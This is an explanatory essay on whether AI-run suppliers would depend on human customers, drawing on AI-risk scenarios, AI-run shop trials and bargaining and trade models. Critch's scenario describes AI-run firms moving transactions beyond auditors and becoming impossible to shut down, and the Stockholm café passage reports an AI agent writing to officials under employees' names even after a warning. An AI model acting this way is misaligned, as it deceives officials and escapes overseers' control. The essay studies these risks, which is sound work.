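# Whether AI-run suppliers would need human customers

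## AI-run suppliers, human customers and the claim that each needs the other

An AI-run supplier is a firm in which AI systems make the decisions about purchasing, pricing, investment and production, regardless of who legally owns it. Only a few small trial shops come close to this today, but economists and writers on AI risk have begun to ask what would happen if such firms came to produce most goods and services. People would depend on these firms, but it is less clear whether the firms would depend on people. This matters because a seller that needs its customers has a reason to offer them decent terms.

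A hospital run by people might buy scan readings from one AI-run firm, deliveries of drugs and blood from another, and electricity from a third. If the three firms stopped selling to it, the hospital would have to close within days, whereas each firm would lose one customer if the hospital stopped buying. The diagnostic firm could use its computers for other work, the delivery firm could reroute its vans, and the power company could sell its electricity to a data center. How much the firms would lose depends on who else is buying and on what the hospital's money could get them that they could not get another way. The question is harder if every hospital, household and government stops buying at once.

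The hospital is a human-run buyer, meaning a household, firm or public body whose decisions people make. The AI-run sector is all AI-run firms, and the human-run sector is all human-run households and organizations. We can picture the two sectors as trading countries, each of which may or may not want what the other has. Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of the gains from a deal, or better terms, than the other side would otherwise give. In bargaining theory, it depends on what each side would lose by walking away.

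The people or AI systems that run a firm need not own it. A teachers' pension fund could own every share of a power company run by AI systems, and the dividends would still go to retired teachers. An investment fund controlled by AI could also own a bakery run by a family. So a firm can owe its profits to people without needing them as customers or workers. Whether ownership could then do for people what trade does now needs a separate argument.

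An AI-run supplier might need four things from people: payments, which it can spend on its own inputs; labor, for work that machines do badly; land that people own, along with its energy and minerals; and legal standing. Legal standing is the recognized capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court, which people and their organizations have and AI systems lack. A supplier can have one of these needs without the others. A delivery firm with no use for a hospital's money may still need the ground under its warehouse. That need helps the landowner, but it helps the hospital only if the landowner cares about hospitals.

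### How the idea of an economy without people developed

The idea that firms could have none of these needs is at least a decade old. In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, people fill every role: an inventor who believes in technology, workers with families to support, a chief executive who wants a yacht, shareholders saving for retirement, and a mother who buys a car. Then an algorithm takes over the battery design, robots take over the assembly line, and a business-running program replaces the chief executive. Each of these changes raises profits, so a company run only for shareholder value would make them. Next, an algorithm-controlled venture fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between other companies of the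 same kind. Alexander called the result an ascended economy, in which economic activity has drifted from human control until no relation between the two remains.

His smallest example has two firms, one that uses steel to make mining robots and one that uses mining robots to make steel. Each accepts money or the other's product as payment, so they can keep operating without an outside buyer. In an ordinary supply chain, if people stopped buying cars, the carmaker would cancel its battery orders, the battery maker would cancel its lithium orders, and so on back to the mine. The two firms would not lose orders this way, because none of their orders starts with a person.

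Alexander doubted that such loops would arise. He reasoned that corporations begin in a world with only human customers, so the earliest must sell to people, the next ones to firms that sell to people, and so on. Nobody wants a loop for its own sake, so nobody would pay to build one. By similar reasoning he expected people to remain the stockholders of last resort, though he added, "is this right?" The remaining possibility was that a loop could form by accident. If a hundred firms stood between a mine and a shopper, and each was slightly off in what it supplied to the next, the far end of the chain could drift a long way from anything the shopper wants. Economists have since modeled an accident of roughly this sort. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some strains of machine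 copy themselves too fast, the market cannot perfectly separate them from the good ones, and human consumption falls to zero in every stable equilibrium.

Alexander's reassurance also has a gap unrelated to accidents. His argument explains why each firm was founded, but not what it would later lose if its human customers went away. A steel company founded to supply carmakers can end up selling nearly all its steel to robot makers.

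Five years later, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), described more fully how firms might get there without anyone intending it. In his story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies turn it into management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives. The most automated firms close deals fastest and form a small economy by trading with one another. They include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything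 given materials, a site and electricity. Together these firms, which Critch calls the production web, can operate with no input from companies outside the group.

One member then develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant, and within a few years software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with generous retirement packages. Everyone else also does well for a time, because the web sells people plenty of goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies' transactions with each other, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts are little help, because antitrust law depends on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the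 time people agree that the web is working against their survival, its facilities are too well defended, and people rely on them too much for basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer have a reason to appease people, and the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not gradually run out.

Critch wrote two variants. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the other, some banks automate and keep pace, governments demand detailed reports, and countries with looser rules attract the business until the stricter ones give way. Both have the same ending as the original story, which Critch uses to argue that competition pushes toward the same result whichever firm or government takes which step.

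In the story, the companies stop needing human labor once the retirement packages are in place, and they have largely stopped needing human money by the time they adopt their own currencies. Yet they keep supplying cheap goods, which is odd given the four needs. People's remaining ability to interfere protects them in that interval, and their value as customers has little to do with it. The story is hypothetical, and Critch stipulates its decisive step, that the web can run on its own inputs, without deriving it. He also leaves the companies' human shareholders with strikingly little power, which is disputed.

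In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this line of thought to present-day economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well because people influence them in two ways. People exert explicit influence on purpose, by choosing what to buy, boycotting, striking, voting, giving to charity or refusing to work in certain industries. They have implicit influence because the systems run on human work and thought, so a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes implicit influence as hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence."

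They give two figures for the United States economy. Consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labor's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The two are linked because most consumers get their money from work. If AI systems take over that work, wages will disappear, and so will household spending unless governments redistribute money on an unprecedented scale. People's explicit influence, through strikes and boycotts, then weakens along with their implicit influence. A strike puts little pressure on a firm that can replace the strikers with AI systems, and a boycott by people with little to spend costs the firm little.

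These figures measure how large a part people play in today's economy, but they are weaker evidence of what firms would lose without them. GDP counts final purchases and leaves out most of what firms sell to each other, so a given supplier may already get most of its revenue from other firms even though consumers do 70% of the final spending. The steady labor share comes from a century in which new machines took over some tasks and left people free to move to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break that pattern, and if they are right, the share's long stability at 60% is not evidence that it will last.

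They also explain why firms would hand over decisions to AI even if nobody wanted the end result. A company that keeps close human oversight falls behind faster rivals. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, but few such requirements apply to AI systems. Once workers and firms expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, which brings the handover closer.

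Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, one more severe than the other. Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but they play a shrinking part in economic decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and because markets stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. In the relative case, the hospital still gets its scans back on time, although it accounts for a sliver of the diagnostic firm's sales and has no say in what the firm builds next. In the absolute case, it cannot afford electricity for which a data center will pay more. Relative disempowerment can also lead to absolute disempowerment, since suppliers have less and less reason to produce for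 buyers whose share of all spending keeps falling.

### How far any firm is AI-run today

All three accounts concern firms that operate without human managers. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a handful of shops. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a store in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reported that June that the store consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and a tablet for checkout. The model chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees stocked the shelves and, without the model's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler. The store lost money. The model didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15,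 priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, and let Anthropic employees repeatedly talk it into discounts.

By December, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), and the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Newer models helped, as did better tools such as a record of what each item had cost. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when the agents got into trouble, for instance when both were ready to lock in a price for January onions, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. AI ran the pricing, but Anthropic gave the shopkeeping agent no means of payment, so that a person would check every purchase and could block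 it.

In 2026, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a San Francisco storefront at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna made nearly all the decisions about the logo, interior, merchandise and hiring of two employees, though the founders signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). In mid-April, a café opened in Stockholm under another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). Willison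 (2026) quotes an account by Andon Labs that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones.

Neither business has made money. The San Francisco shop was about $13,000 down early on, and Luna estimated that it had to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to a Bloomberg story that the Ukrainian site bzh.life relayed in *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Rent alone is about $250 a day. An SFGate reporter who visited the shop, excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that by September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and revenue lagged far behind token costs, the fees for running the model.

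The Stockholm café started better. It took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, as PYMNTS reported in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, although by the time AP visited, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, much of it spent on setup. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days token costs matched or exceeded revenue, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. Those token costs cover only the AI manager, not rent, wages or coffee. Ten customers would each have to spend over 300 kronor to match the average daily revenue of the first two weeks.

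How much the agents decide is debatable. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having zero human "decision-makers." The SFGate reporter thought people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions, and one of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage that Slashdot reproduces, that it was "almost like I'm running the store," with an AI that has a checklist. Andon Labs legally employs the clerks and guarantees their pay.

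Mona's troubles with Swedish paperwork are more telling, because they show what happens when one of the four needs is not met. Much Swedish business requires BankID, a digital identity that Mona could not use. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, the agent therefore picked suppliers that did not require it, and signed a three-year electricity contract with the utility Vattenfall for that reason alone, without comparing prices. When it applied for an alcohol license, it wrote to officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee, promised to stop after a warning, and soon did it again under a colleague's name. Business registration and tax filings required BankID, so it had to ask people for help. The café still opened, but Mona's lack of legal standing narrowed the choice of suppliers and so weakened the café's bargaining position.

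Losses at shops like these are weak evidence of what AI-run firms will manage in a few years. Andon Labs set the shops up to find out where agents fail, and its founders told reporters that they did not expect the San Francisco store to make much money. The trials are better evidence of what such a firm needs now, which includes baristas, a leased room and somebody who can sign a tax return. Every sale so far has been to a person, but Andon Labs has kept the shops open with its own money, for the sake of research. It could go on doing so even if nobody in Stockholm bought coffee there.

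## How needing a customer gives the customer bargaining power

Without access to BankID, the Stockholm café had a poor outside option when it bought electricity. A party's outside option is the best it can get if it walks away from a deal. A seller will not accept less than it could get elsewhere, and a buyer will not pay so much that its outside option looks better. Usually a range of prices between those limits suits both sides, and bargaining settles where in that range the price falls.

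### Dividing the gain from a deal

Suppose a batch of scan readings is worth 100 to the hospital and costs the AI-run diagnostic firm 20 to produce. A deal then creates a gain of 80, and any price between 20 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such a gain. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that gives the largest product when the two sides' gains, each measured against having no agreement, are multiplied together. If only money is at stake and neither side minds risk more than the other, the product is largest when the gains are equal. For example, 40 times 40 is 1,600, whereas 50 times 30 is 1,500. The hospital therefore pays 60, and each side gains 40.

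Now suppose the hospital needs its scans read just as badly, but an AI-run logistics company wants the same computers, and the diagnostic firm would earn 30 after costs by serving it. The firm can get that 30 without the hospital, so only the remaining 50 depends on their deal. The hospital keeps half of that, 25, and pays 75. If the other sale would earn the firm 60, the hospital keeps 10 and pays 90. If it would earn 90, the firm would want at least 110 for readings worth 100 to the hospital, so they make no deal.

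### Threats that a supplier would not carry out

Under this calculation, the logistics company can push up the price the hospital pays, even when the diagnostic firm would rather not deal with the logistics company. If the firm makes 40 from the hospital and could make 30 elsewhere, it would lose 10 by leaving. If the hospital knows this, it has little reason to pay more when the firm threatens to leave.

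A model of the haggling can show when such a threat works. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyzes bargainers who take turns making offers. Either side can refuse and make a counteroffer, but delay makes a deal worth less to both, because people prefer money sooner or because the talks may collapse. Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value to each side per round. The opener must offer the other side as much as that side could get by refusing and making the next offer. Call the opener's share of the gain x. The other side could get x one round later, which is worth 0.9x now, so x = 1 − 0.9x, and x is about 0.53. The opener gets 42 of the 80 and the other side 38. If the loss is 1% per round, the split is 40.2 to 39.8. As the loss shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches Nash's equal split.

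In this model, an outside option affects the split only if it is worth more than the firm already expects from the deal. The diagnostic firm expects 40, so an alternative worth 30 changes nothing. If the alternative is worth 60, the hospital must give the firm 60 to keep it from leaving, and the hospital is left with 20.

| Supplier's profit from the other sale | Buyer keeps, if they split the remaining gain equally | Buyer keeps, with alternating offers |
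|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 25 | 40 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | No deal | No deal |

If the other sale would earn the supplier d, the buyer keeps (80 − d)/2 under the first rule, so it loses half a unit for every unit that d rises. Under the second rule, the buyer keeps 40 until d reaches 40, and then loses one unit for every unit that d rises. If d started at 5 and doubled every year, the hospital's gain under the second rule would stay the same for three years and disappear in the fourth. A human-run buyer's leverage could therefore hold steady for a long time and then fall quickly, so stable prices would be poor evidence that suppliers still needed the buyer.

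There is some experimental support for the second rule, that an outside option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually leave to take it. In *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), this rule predicted results well compared with the conventional practice of counting every outside option in full. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) tested how much depends on who can leave and when. In theory, the side that makes the first offer does much better if it too can walk out after a refusal, because the other side can no longer gain by stalling. The results matched the theory once Sloof allowed for a sizable number of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes. An AI-run supplier with another buyer waiting would be in this stronger position, but it is hard to know whether the AI systems bargaining for it would share the subjects' dislike of unequal deals.

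The sudden fall also happens only if the supplier must leave one buyer to serve the other. If the diagnostic firm can rent its computers to the logistics company by the hour while it haggles with the hospital, that income counts in full, as in the first rule, and the hospital's terms get worse gradually. Computing time may often be sold this way. The second rule better fits a supplier that must sign a year's contract or refit a plant to serve another customer.

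Both columns also assume that delay hurts the two sides equally, which overstates the bargaining power of a hospital that would have to close within days. If delay hurts the hospital three times as much as it hurts the supplier, the hospital gets a quarter of the gain, or 20, in the alternating-offers model, even when the supplier has nobody else to sell to. A month's stock of drugs or a backup generator would improve the hospital's terms, even though the supplier would need the hospital no more than before.

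### Dependence as the source of power

The sociologist Emerson reached a similar view of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relationship, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere.

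Emerson illustrated this with two children who have only each other to play with, so they take turns. A third child moves into the neighborhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates slowly comes to dominate the first friendship, perhaps without either child understanding why. The other child wants company as much as before and has done nothing wrong. The hospital is in that child's position when the logistics company appears.

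The weaker side can restore the balance in four ways, according to Emerson. It can want less of what the other side controls, find other sources, give the stronger side more reason to want the relationship, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition. The hospital could order fewer scans, train its own radiologists, offer the firm something it values, or join with other buyers. Emerson expected people to make the relationship more attractive mainly by giving the stronger side status, which is easy to give and which recipients often prize. An AI-run firm may have no use for status, in which case a human-run buyer would have to offer payments, labor, land or legal standing.

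The economist Albert Hirschman applied this reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade gives a country power by supplying goods it could use in a war and by letting it threaten to stop trading. The threat is stronger the more the partner gains from the trade and the harder that trade would be to replace. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors to the southeast. By the late 1930s, Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for a tiny part of German trade. If trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for most of its exports, while the effect on Germany would have been small.

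In Hirschman's account, a good deal can create dependence. The more Bulgaria gained from selling to Germany, the more it stood to lose if that trade stopped. Similarly, the low prices offered by Critch's production web benefit human-run buyers, but they also give those buyers more to lose if they stop buying from it, especially once the human-run firms that made the same goods have closed.

Mutual dependence is how much the two sides together would lose if they stopped dealing with each other, and power imbalance is the difference between their losses. Studies of firms commonly measure mutual dependence as the sum or average of the two sides' dependencies, and imbalance as their ratio (Wu et al.). Two casual acquaintances may be as evenly balanced as two lifelong business partners, but the partners have far more power over each other.

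In the scan example with alternating offers, the hospital pays 60. When the supplier has no other buyer, each side would lose 40 without a deal, so mutual dependence is 80 and the imbalance is zero. If the supplier gains an alternative worth 30, it would lose only 10 without a deal, while the hospital would still lose 40. Mutual dependence falls to 50 and the imbalance rises to 30, but the price stays at 60.

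### Evidence from mergers and carmakers

Research on how firms deal with those they depend on has often failed to separate these two quantities. *Resource Dependence Theory*, a meta-analysis of that research, notes that many studies find that dependence leads firms into arrangements with one another, while others find no effect or the opposite. Combining the two quantities could produce these conflicting results if they work in opposite directions.

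A firm that depends on a supplier can end that dependence by merging with it. *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (Casciaro and Piskorski, 2005) studied mergers between industries among US public companies from 1985 to 2000, and found that mutual dependence drove mergers while power imbalance hindered them. Both give a firm a motive to merge, but a strong partner that benefits from the present arrangement may resist, and a weak firm has a better chance of overcoming that resistance when the strong partner also has a lot to lose. Merging was therefore least available in the lopsided relationships where the weaker firm might want it most. A human-run buyer that hoped to buy its AI-run supplier could face the same difficulty, though merger counts don't show what prices the weaker firms paid in the meantime.

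Gulati and Sytch (2007) looked more directly at how customers fare. They surveyed people who bought components for Ford and Chrysler, and 131 of those they approached (55%) replied. Each buyer answered questions about the two largest suppliers of one part. Excluding incomplete answers and parts the carmakers made themselves left 151 relationships with 113 suppliers. The survey measured the carmaker's dependence by asking how hard it would be to switch and how available other suppliers were. It measured the supplier's dependence by asking what share of its sales went to the carmaker and whether it would face a serious financial crisis if the carmaker left. The buyers then rated each supplier against the best alternative on a seven-point scale, on factors such as price, product quality and defect rates.

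A one-point rise in mutual dependence went with a performance score 0.57 points higher, while a one-point rise in the carmaker's power advantage went with a score about 0.3 points lower. The supplier's advantage had no clear effect. The two scales vary by different amounts, so standard deviations give a fairer comparison. An increase of one standard deviation went with a score about half a point higher for mutual dependence and about 0.15 points lower for carmaker advantage. Carmakers also give more business to suppliers that perform well, which would produce a correlation even if dependence had no effect on performance. The researchers estimated the effects in both directions at once and still found that dependence improved performance.

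The customer with more bargaining power therefore did slightly worse, the opposite of what Gulati and Sytch had predicted. They suggest that carmakers pressed dependent suppliers for a bigger share and damaged the cooperation that made the relationship valuable. One manager told them that "bullying the supplier does not pay in the long run." Firms with high mutual dependence worked together more on design, cost and quality and exchanged better information, which accounted for most of the benefit, while trust did not seem to play a part.

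Piskorski and Casciaro argue that when two sides depend heavily on each other, unfairness makes them trade less and gain less from each deal. Past some point, the stronger side gets a larger share of a much smaller gain and ends up worse off than it would be with an equal partner. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 support this prediction.

These findings are weak grounds for expecting an AI-run supplier to avoid exploiting its human customers out of self-interest. In both studies, the stronger side loses because the weaker side can withhold something valuable, such as effort, information or further trade. A hospital cannot do without electricity, so it will not buy much less when the price is unfair, and a power company does not need the hospital's help with design. Suppliers with an advantage did the carmakers no harm, but Gulati and Sytch suggest that small suppliers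 did not dare to exploit giant customers that could retaliate in other dealings, and often lacked the money and management time to try. An AI-run power company facing a single hospital would have neither problem. The study also covers only two carmakers and relies on one side's answers.

A 1994 study of American furniture dealers by Provan and Gassenheimer, cited by Gulati and Sytch, offers better evidence of restraint by strong sellers. It found that powerful suppliers were much less likely to interfere with the profit margins, sales quotas and territories of dealers they had a close relationship with. But those suppliers still relied on dealers to reach furniture buyers.

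### Buyers that no supplier needs

Most people buy from firms that do not need their individual business. A single shopper has no leverage over any supermarket, but competition still protects her. A supermarket does not charge her the most she would pay for milk, because she could buy it at another shop nearby.

The same could happen with scan readings. If two diagnostic firms both have idle computers, each would rather sell to the hospital at 59 than lose the business to a rival at 60. They undercut each other until the price is just above the cost of 20, and the hospital keeps nearly 80, which is nearly twice what it got from a lone supplier with no other customer. The hospital does better because its own outside option has improved, so suppliers' need for buyers is not the only thing that protects buyers. A human radiologist who would do the work for 45 would also protect the hospital,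 since no AI-run firm could then charge more than 45.

However, competition only pushes the price down to cost, which includes the profit a supplier gives up by serving this buyer instead of another. If each diagnostic firm could make a profit of 30 from AI-run customers, neither would sell to the hospital below 50. If they could make 60, neither would sell below 80, and if they could make 90, neither would sell below 110. The hospital keeps 80 when the firms have no alternative customers, 50 and 20 in the first two cases, and nothing in the third. Once the alternative is worth more than 40, the hospital does no better than it would with a lone supplier in the alternating-offers model. Whether it faces one supplier or two, it loses the service when AI-run buyers will pay more for the capacity than the service is worth to the hospital.

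The diagnostic firms could respond to the higher demand by buying more computers. If they can keep adding capacity at a cost of 20 per batch until there is enough for everyone, competition will bring the price back to 20, and heavy demand from AI-run firms will do human-run buyers no lasting harm. This holds as long as nothing needed for the new capacity is scarce. Suppose instead that electricity makes up half of the 20, and that AI-run buyers bid its price up ninefold. A batch then costs 100 to produce, and the hospital gains nothing by buying it, however fiercely the diagnostic firms compete. How likely this is depends mainly on how scarce land, energy and minerals are.

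Competition also requires at least two suppliers that find the hospital worth serving and do not agree to keep prices up. That is less certain for products that only people use. If human spending shrinks, a market that once supported five wheelchair makers might support only one, and buyers would again have to bargain with a single supplier.

### One customer and all customers

A supplier often needs customers as a group even when it could do without any one of them. Suppose the diagnostic firm has capacity for 100 batches, and 100 hospitals each want one. AI-run firms would buy at most ten batches, each at a profit to the supplier of 60. If a hospital bargains alone, the supplier can sell its batch to an AI-run firm instead and make that 60, so under alternating offers the hospital pays 80 and keeps 20. Every other hospital is in the same position, even though the supplier could replace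 only ten of them in total.

If the hospitals bargain as one, the total gain is 8,000, half of which is 4,000. The supplier's alternative is to sell ten batches for 600 and leave the rest of its computers idle, so its threat to leave is not credible. The hospitals pay 60 each and keep 40. Bargaining as one is Emerson's fourth remedy. He specified that the weaker parties must deal with the stronger party as a single actor, not merely know one another.

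The benefit disappears if AI-run firms would take all 100 batches at the same profit. The supplier could then earn 6,000 without the hospitals, so they would get 20 each, the same as they got alone. A buyers' coalition works by leaving the supplier without other customers, so it needs to include most of the buyers who would take up the capacity. Even a coalition of all human-run buyers could fail if AI-run firms could buy what it refused.

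Even when a coalition is large enough to win a lower price, its members have to keep bargaining together. The supplier can offer one hospital a price of 50 to leave the coalition, which is better than the 60 the coalition hopes to win for everyone. A hospital that runs out of readings in the first week may settle for 80. The coalition therefore needs a way to stop members from making separate deals, and enough stocks or substitutes to last through a stoppage. It may also need legal permission, because competition law can treat an agreement among buyers to force prices down as a cartel.

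Governments can meet some of these conditions. A national health service buys for a whole country and can forbid its hospitals to buy on their own, and a legislature can exempt a buying group from competition law. American hospitals already buy many of their supplies through group purchasing organizations. Households in dozens of countries would find it much harder to act together against a supplier of food or electricity, since they would have to agree across borders and could not go long without either.

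## What a human customer's payment is worth to an AI-run supplier

Even buyers who act together can withhold only their money, and money is useful to a supplier only for what it can buy. When a hospital pays an AI-run diagnostic firm for a batch of scan readings, the firm gains whatever that money will buy, such as electricity, a new computer or a roof repair. If a human roofer does the repair, the firm has in effect traded scan readings for human labor. But the firm may instead buy electricity from an AI-run power company, which spends the money on a turbine from an AI-run manufacturer, which spends it on steel from an AI-run steelworks.

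The diagnostic firm has no reason to care which of these happens. It accepts the hospital's money because the power company will accept it in turn. For the AI-run sector as a whole, the difference is large. If no firm in the sector ever buys anything from people, the sector has given away the readings and received only a claim on its own products. Individual firms could still keep selling to people long after the sector had stopped gaining from it, because people's money would still buy as much as anyone else's, but people would eventually run out of money.

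### Two sectors that trade like countries

A country pays for its imports by exporting, by collecting income from property it owns abroad, or by selling that property and borrowing. The same bookkeeping applies to the human-run and AI-run sectors. In any year:

*purchases from the AI-run sector = labor sold to it + payments for the use of land + payments for permissions + income from assets + assets sold*

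Land here includes energy and minerals. Permissions are things that only people and their institutions can grant, such as an operating license or a signature on a contract. The taxes that AI-run firms pay count as payment for permission to operate in a country. Income from assets is mostly dividends and interest. The assets people sell can be shares, buildings or money they have already saved, and borrowing counts as selling a promise to pay later.

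Payments between people do not appear in the equation because they cancel out. When a teacher pays a barber, the human-run sector has as much money as before. People could do plenty of business with one another and still be unable to pay an AI-run firm to read a single scan.

Suppose people spend 100 a year buying from the AI-run sector. They earn 85 by selling it labor, land use and permissions, and another 15 from assets worth 300 that return 5% a year. Their income equals their spending, so this can go on indefinitely. If their sales fall to 75, they must sell assets worth 10 to keep spending 100. That lowers their income the next year, so they have to sell slightly more each year until they have no assets left.

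| Yearly sales to the AI-run sector | How long people can keep buying 100 a year |
|---|---|
| 85 | Indefinitely |
| 75 | Nearly 19 years |
| 45 | About six and a half years |
| 0 | A little over three years |

After that, people can buy only as much as they sell. A small shortfall can look harmless for a long time. In the second row, people still have 174 of their 300 after ten years.

The result depends on the return on the assets. If a fast-growing AI-run sector paid 20% instead of 5%, assets of 300 would bring in 60 a year, and people who sold only 45 could go on buying 100 forever. Income from shares could therefore replace much of people's income from trade, as long as they keep ownership of the shares. The totals also combine people in very different positions. A tenant with no savings has to stop buying in the year her wages stop, while her landlord may never have to.

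### Where the money ends up

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how money moves between agents from one round of spending to the next. An agent can be a person, an AI system or a group, such as everyone in a country. Each agent always divides its spending in the same proportions between itself and the others, and the total amount of money never changes.

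Suppose people spend a fraction p of their money on AI-run suppliers in each round, and those suppliers spend a fraction q of theirs on people. Each group's holdings stop changing when the two flows are equal. If people hold a share H of all money, this happens when pH = q(1 − H), so H = q/(p + q).

With p and q both at 0.5, people end up with half of all money. If only q falls, they end up with about 9% at a q of 0.05 and about 1% at 0.005. Their share also falls quickly. If they start with half of the money and q is 0.005, they have about 25% after one round, 13% after two and 7% after three.

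People's purchases shrink in proportion, from 25% of all money in each round to about 0.5%. They could still buy as much as before if the prices of AI-run suppliers' products fell to one-fiftieth over the same period. This would be relative disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense.

People could try to keep more of their money by buying less from AI-run suppliers. With q at 0.005, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.05 leaves them with 9% of all money instead of 1%. However, they still cannot buy more from the AI-run sector, because their spending there is limited by what the sector spends on them. They use the extra money to buy from one another.

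### When each side would rather not trade

Cai and colleagues then ask how agents would spend if they cared only about their average benefit per round in the very long run. A dollar that people spend on a human baker stays with people, who can spend it again, but if they spend it at an AI-run bakery, it leaves them, and how soon it comes back depends on q.

In the most favorable case, AI-run suppliers spend all their money on people in every round. If people also spend all their money on these suppliers, they hold half of all money, compared with nearly all of it if they bought almost nothing from them. Buying from AI-run suppliers therefore halves the money people have, so it is worthwhile only if each dollar brings at least twice the benefit it otherwise would.

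People gain by buying more from AI-run suppliers only if those suppliers offer more than 1 + 1/q times as much utility (the economist's measure of benefit) per dollar as people can get from their own production. This threshold rises as q falls.

| Share of AI-run suppliers' money spent on people (q) | Share of all money people end up with, if p = 0.5 | How many times the benefit per dollar suppliers must offer |
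|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.005 | 1% | 201 |

The suppliers face the same kind of test. A dollar they spend on people must bring them at least twice what it would bring if they spent it on their own production. If either side fails its test, the only equilibrium is no trade. An equilibrium here is a pattern of spending that no agent can improve on by changing only its own part. If both sides pass, they may trade fully, which gives the largest total benefit, or partly. No trade is still an equilibrium, though, because a side that started buying alone would send away money that never came back.

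The result that gives the paper its title concerns two powerful AI agents and two less capable people. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either person. An AI agent that was buying from a person would benefit more by buying from itself, and it would also keep the money, so neither AI agent buys from people. A person who bought from an AI agent would then lose money every round, with none coming back, and end up with nothing. The people therefore trade only with each other and gain nothing from the AI agents, however capable those agents are.

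In this argument, people refuse to buy from the AI agents, but the agents could still want to sell to them. Cai and colleagues give another example of a buyer turning down a better product. One agent could get 9.8 units of benefit per dollar from a supplier that spends only 1% of its money on that agent. In the long run, the agent does slightly better by buying from a supplier that offers 1 unit per dollar but spends half of its money on the agent, because the agent then ends up with about 27% of all money instead of less than 3%.

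### Why real buyers would probably keep buying

These results depend on prices staying fixed. When a country cannot sell its exports, its currency or wages usually fall until its goods are cheap enough to sell. That is why countries that are worse than their trading partners at making everything still export something. Suppose a robot can inspect an AI-run firm's roof for $40 and a person asks $60. The model assumes the person will always ask $60, but in a market he might ask $35 after a few weeks without work, and the firm would hire him. The proof that trade must stop would then fail, because it requires every AI seller to offer more per dollar than every person.

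But cheaper labor does not necessarily restore people's spending power. If people halve what they charge, the AI-run sector must buy more than twice as much from them before its total spending on them rises. People also cannot work for long at a wage that does not cover food. Flexible prices are a good reason to doubt that trade would stop altogether, but a weaker reason to expect that people could buy much with their earnings.

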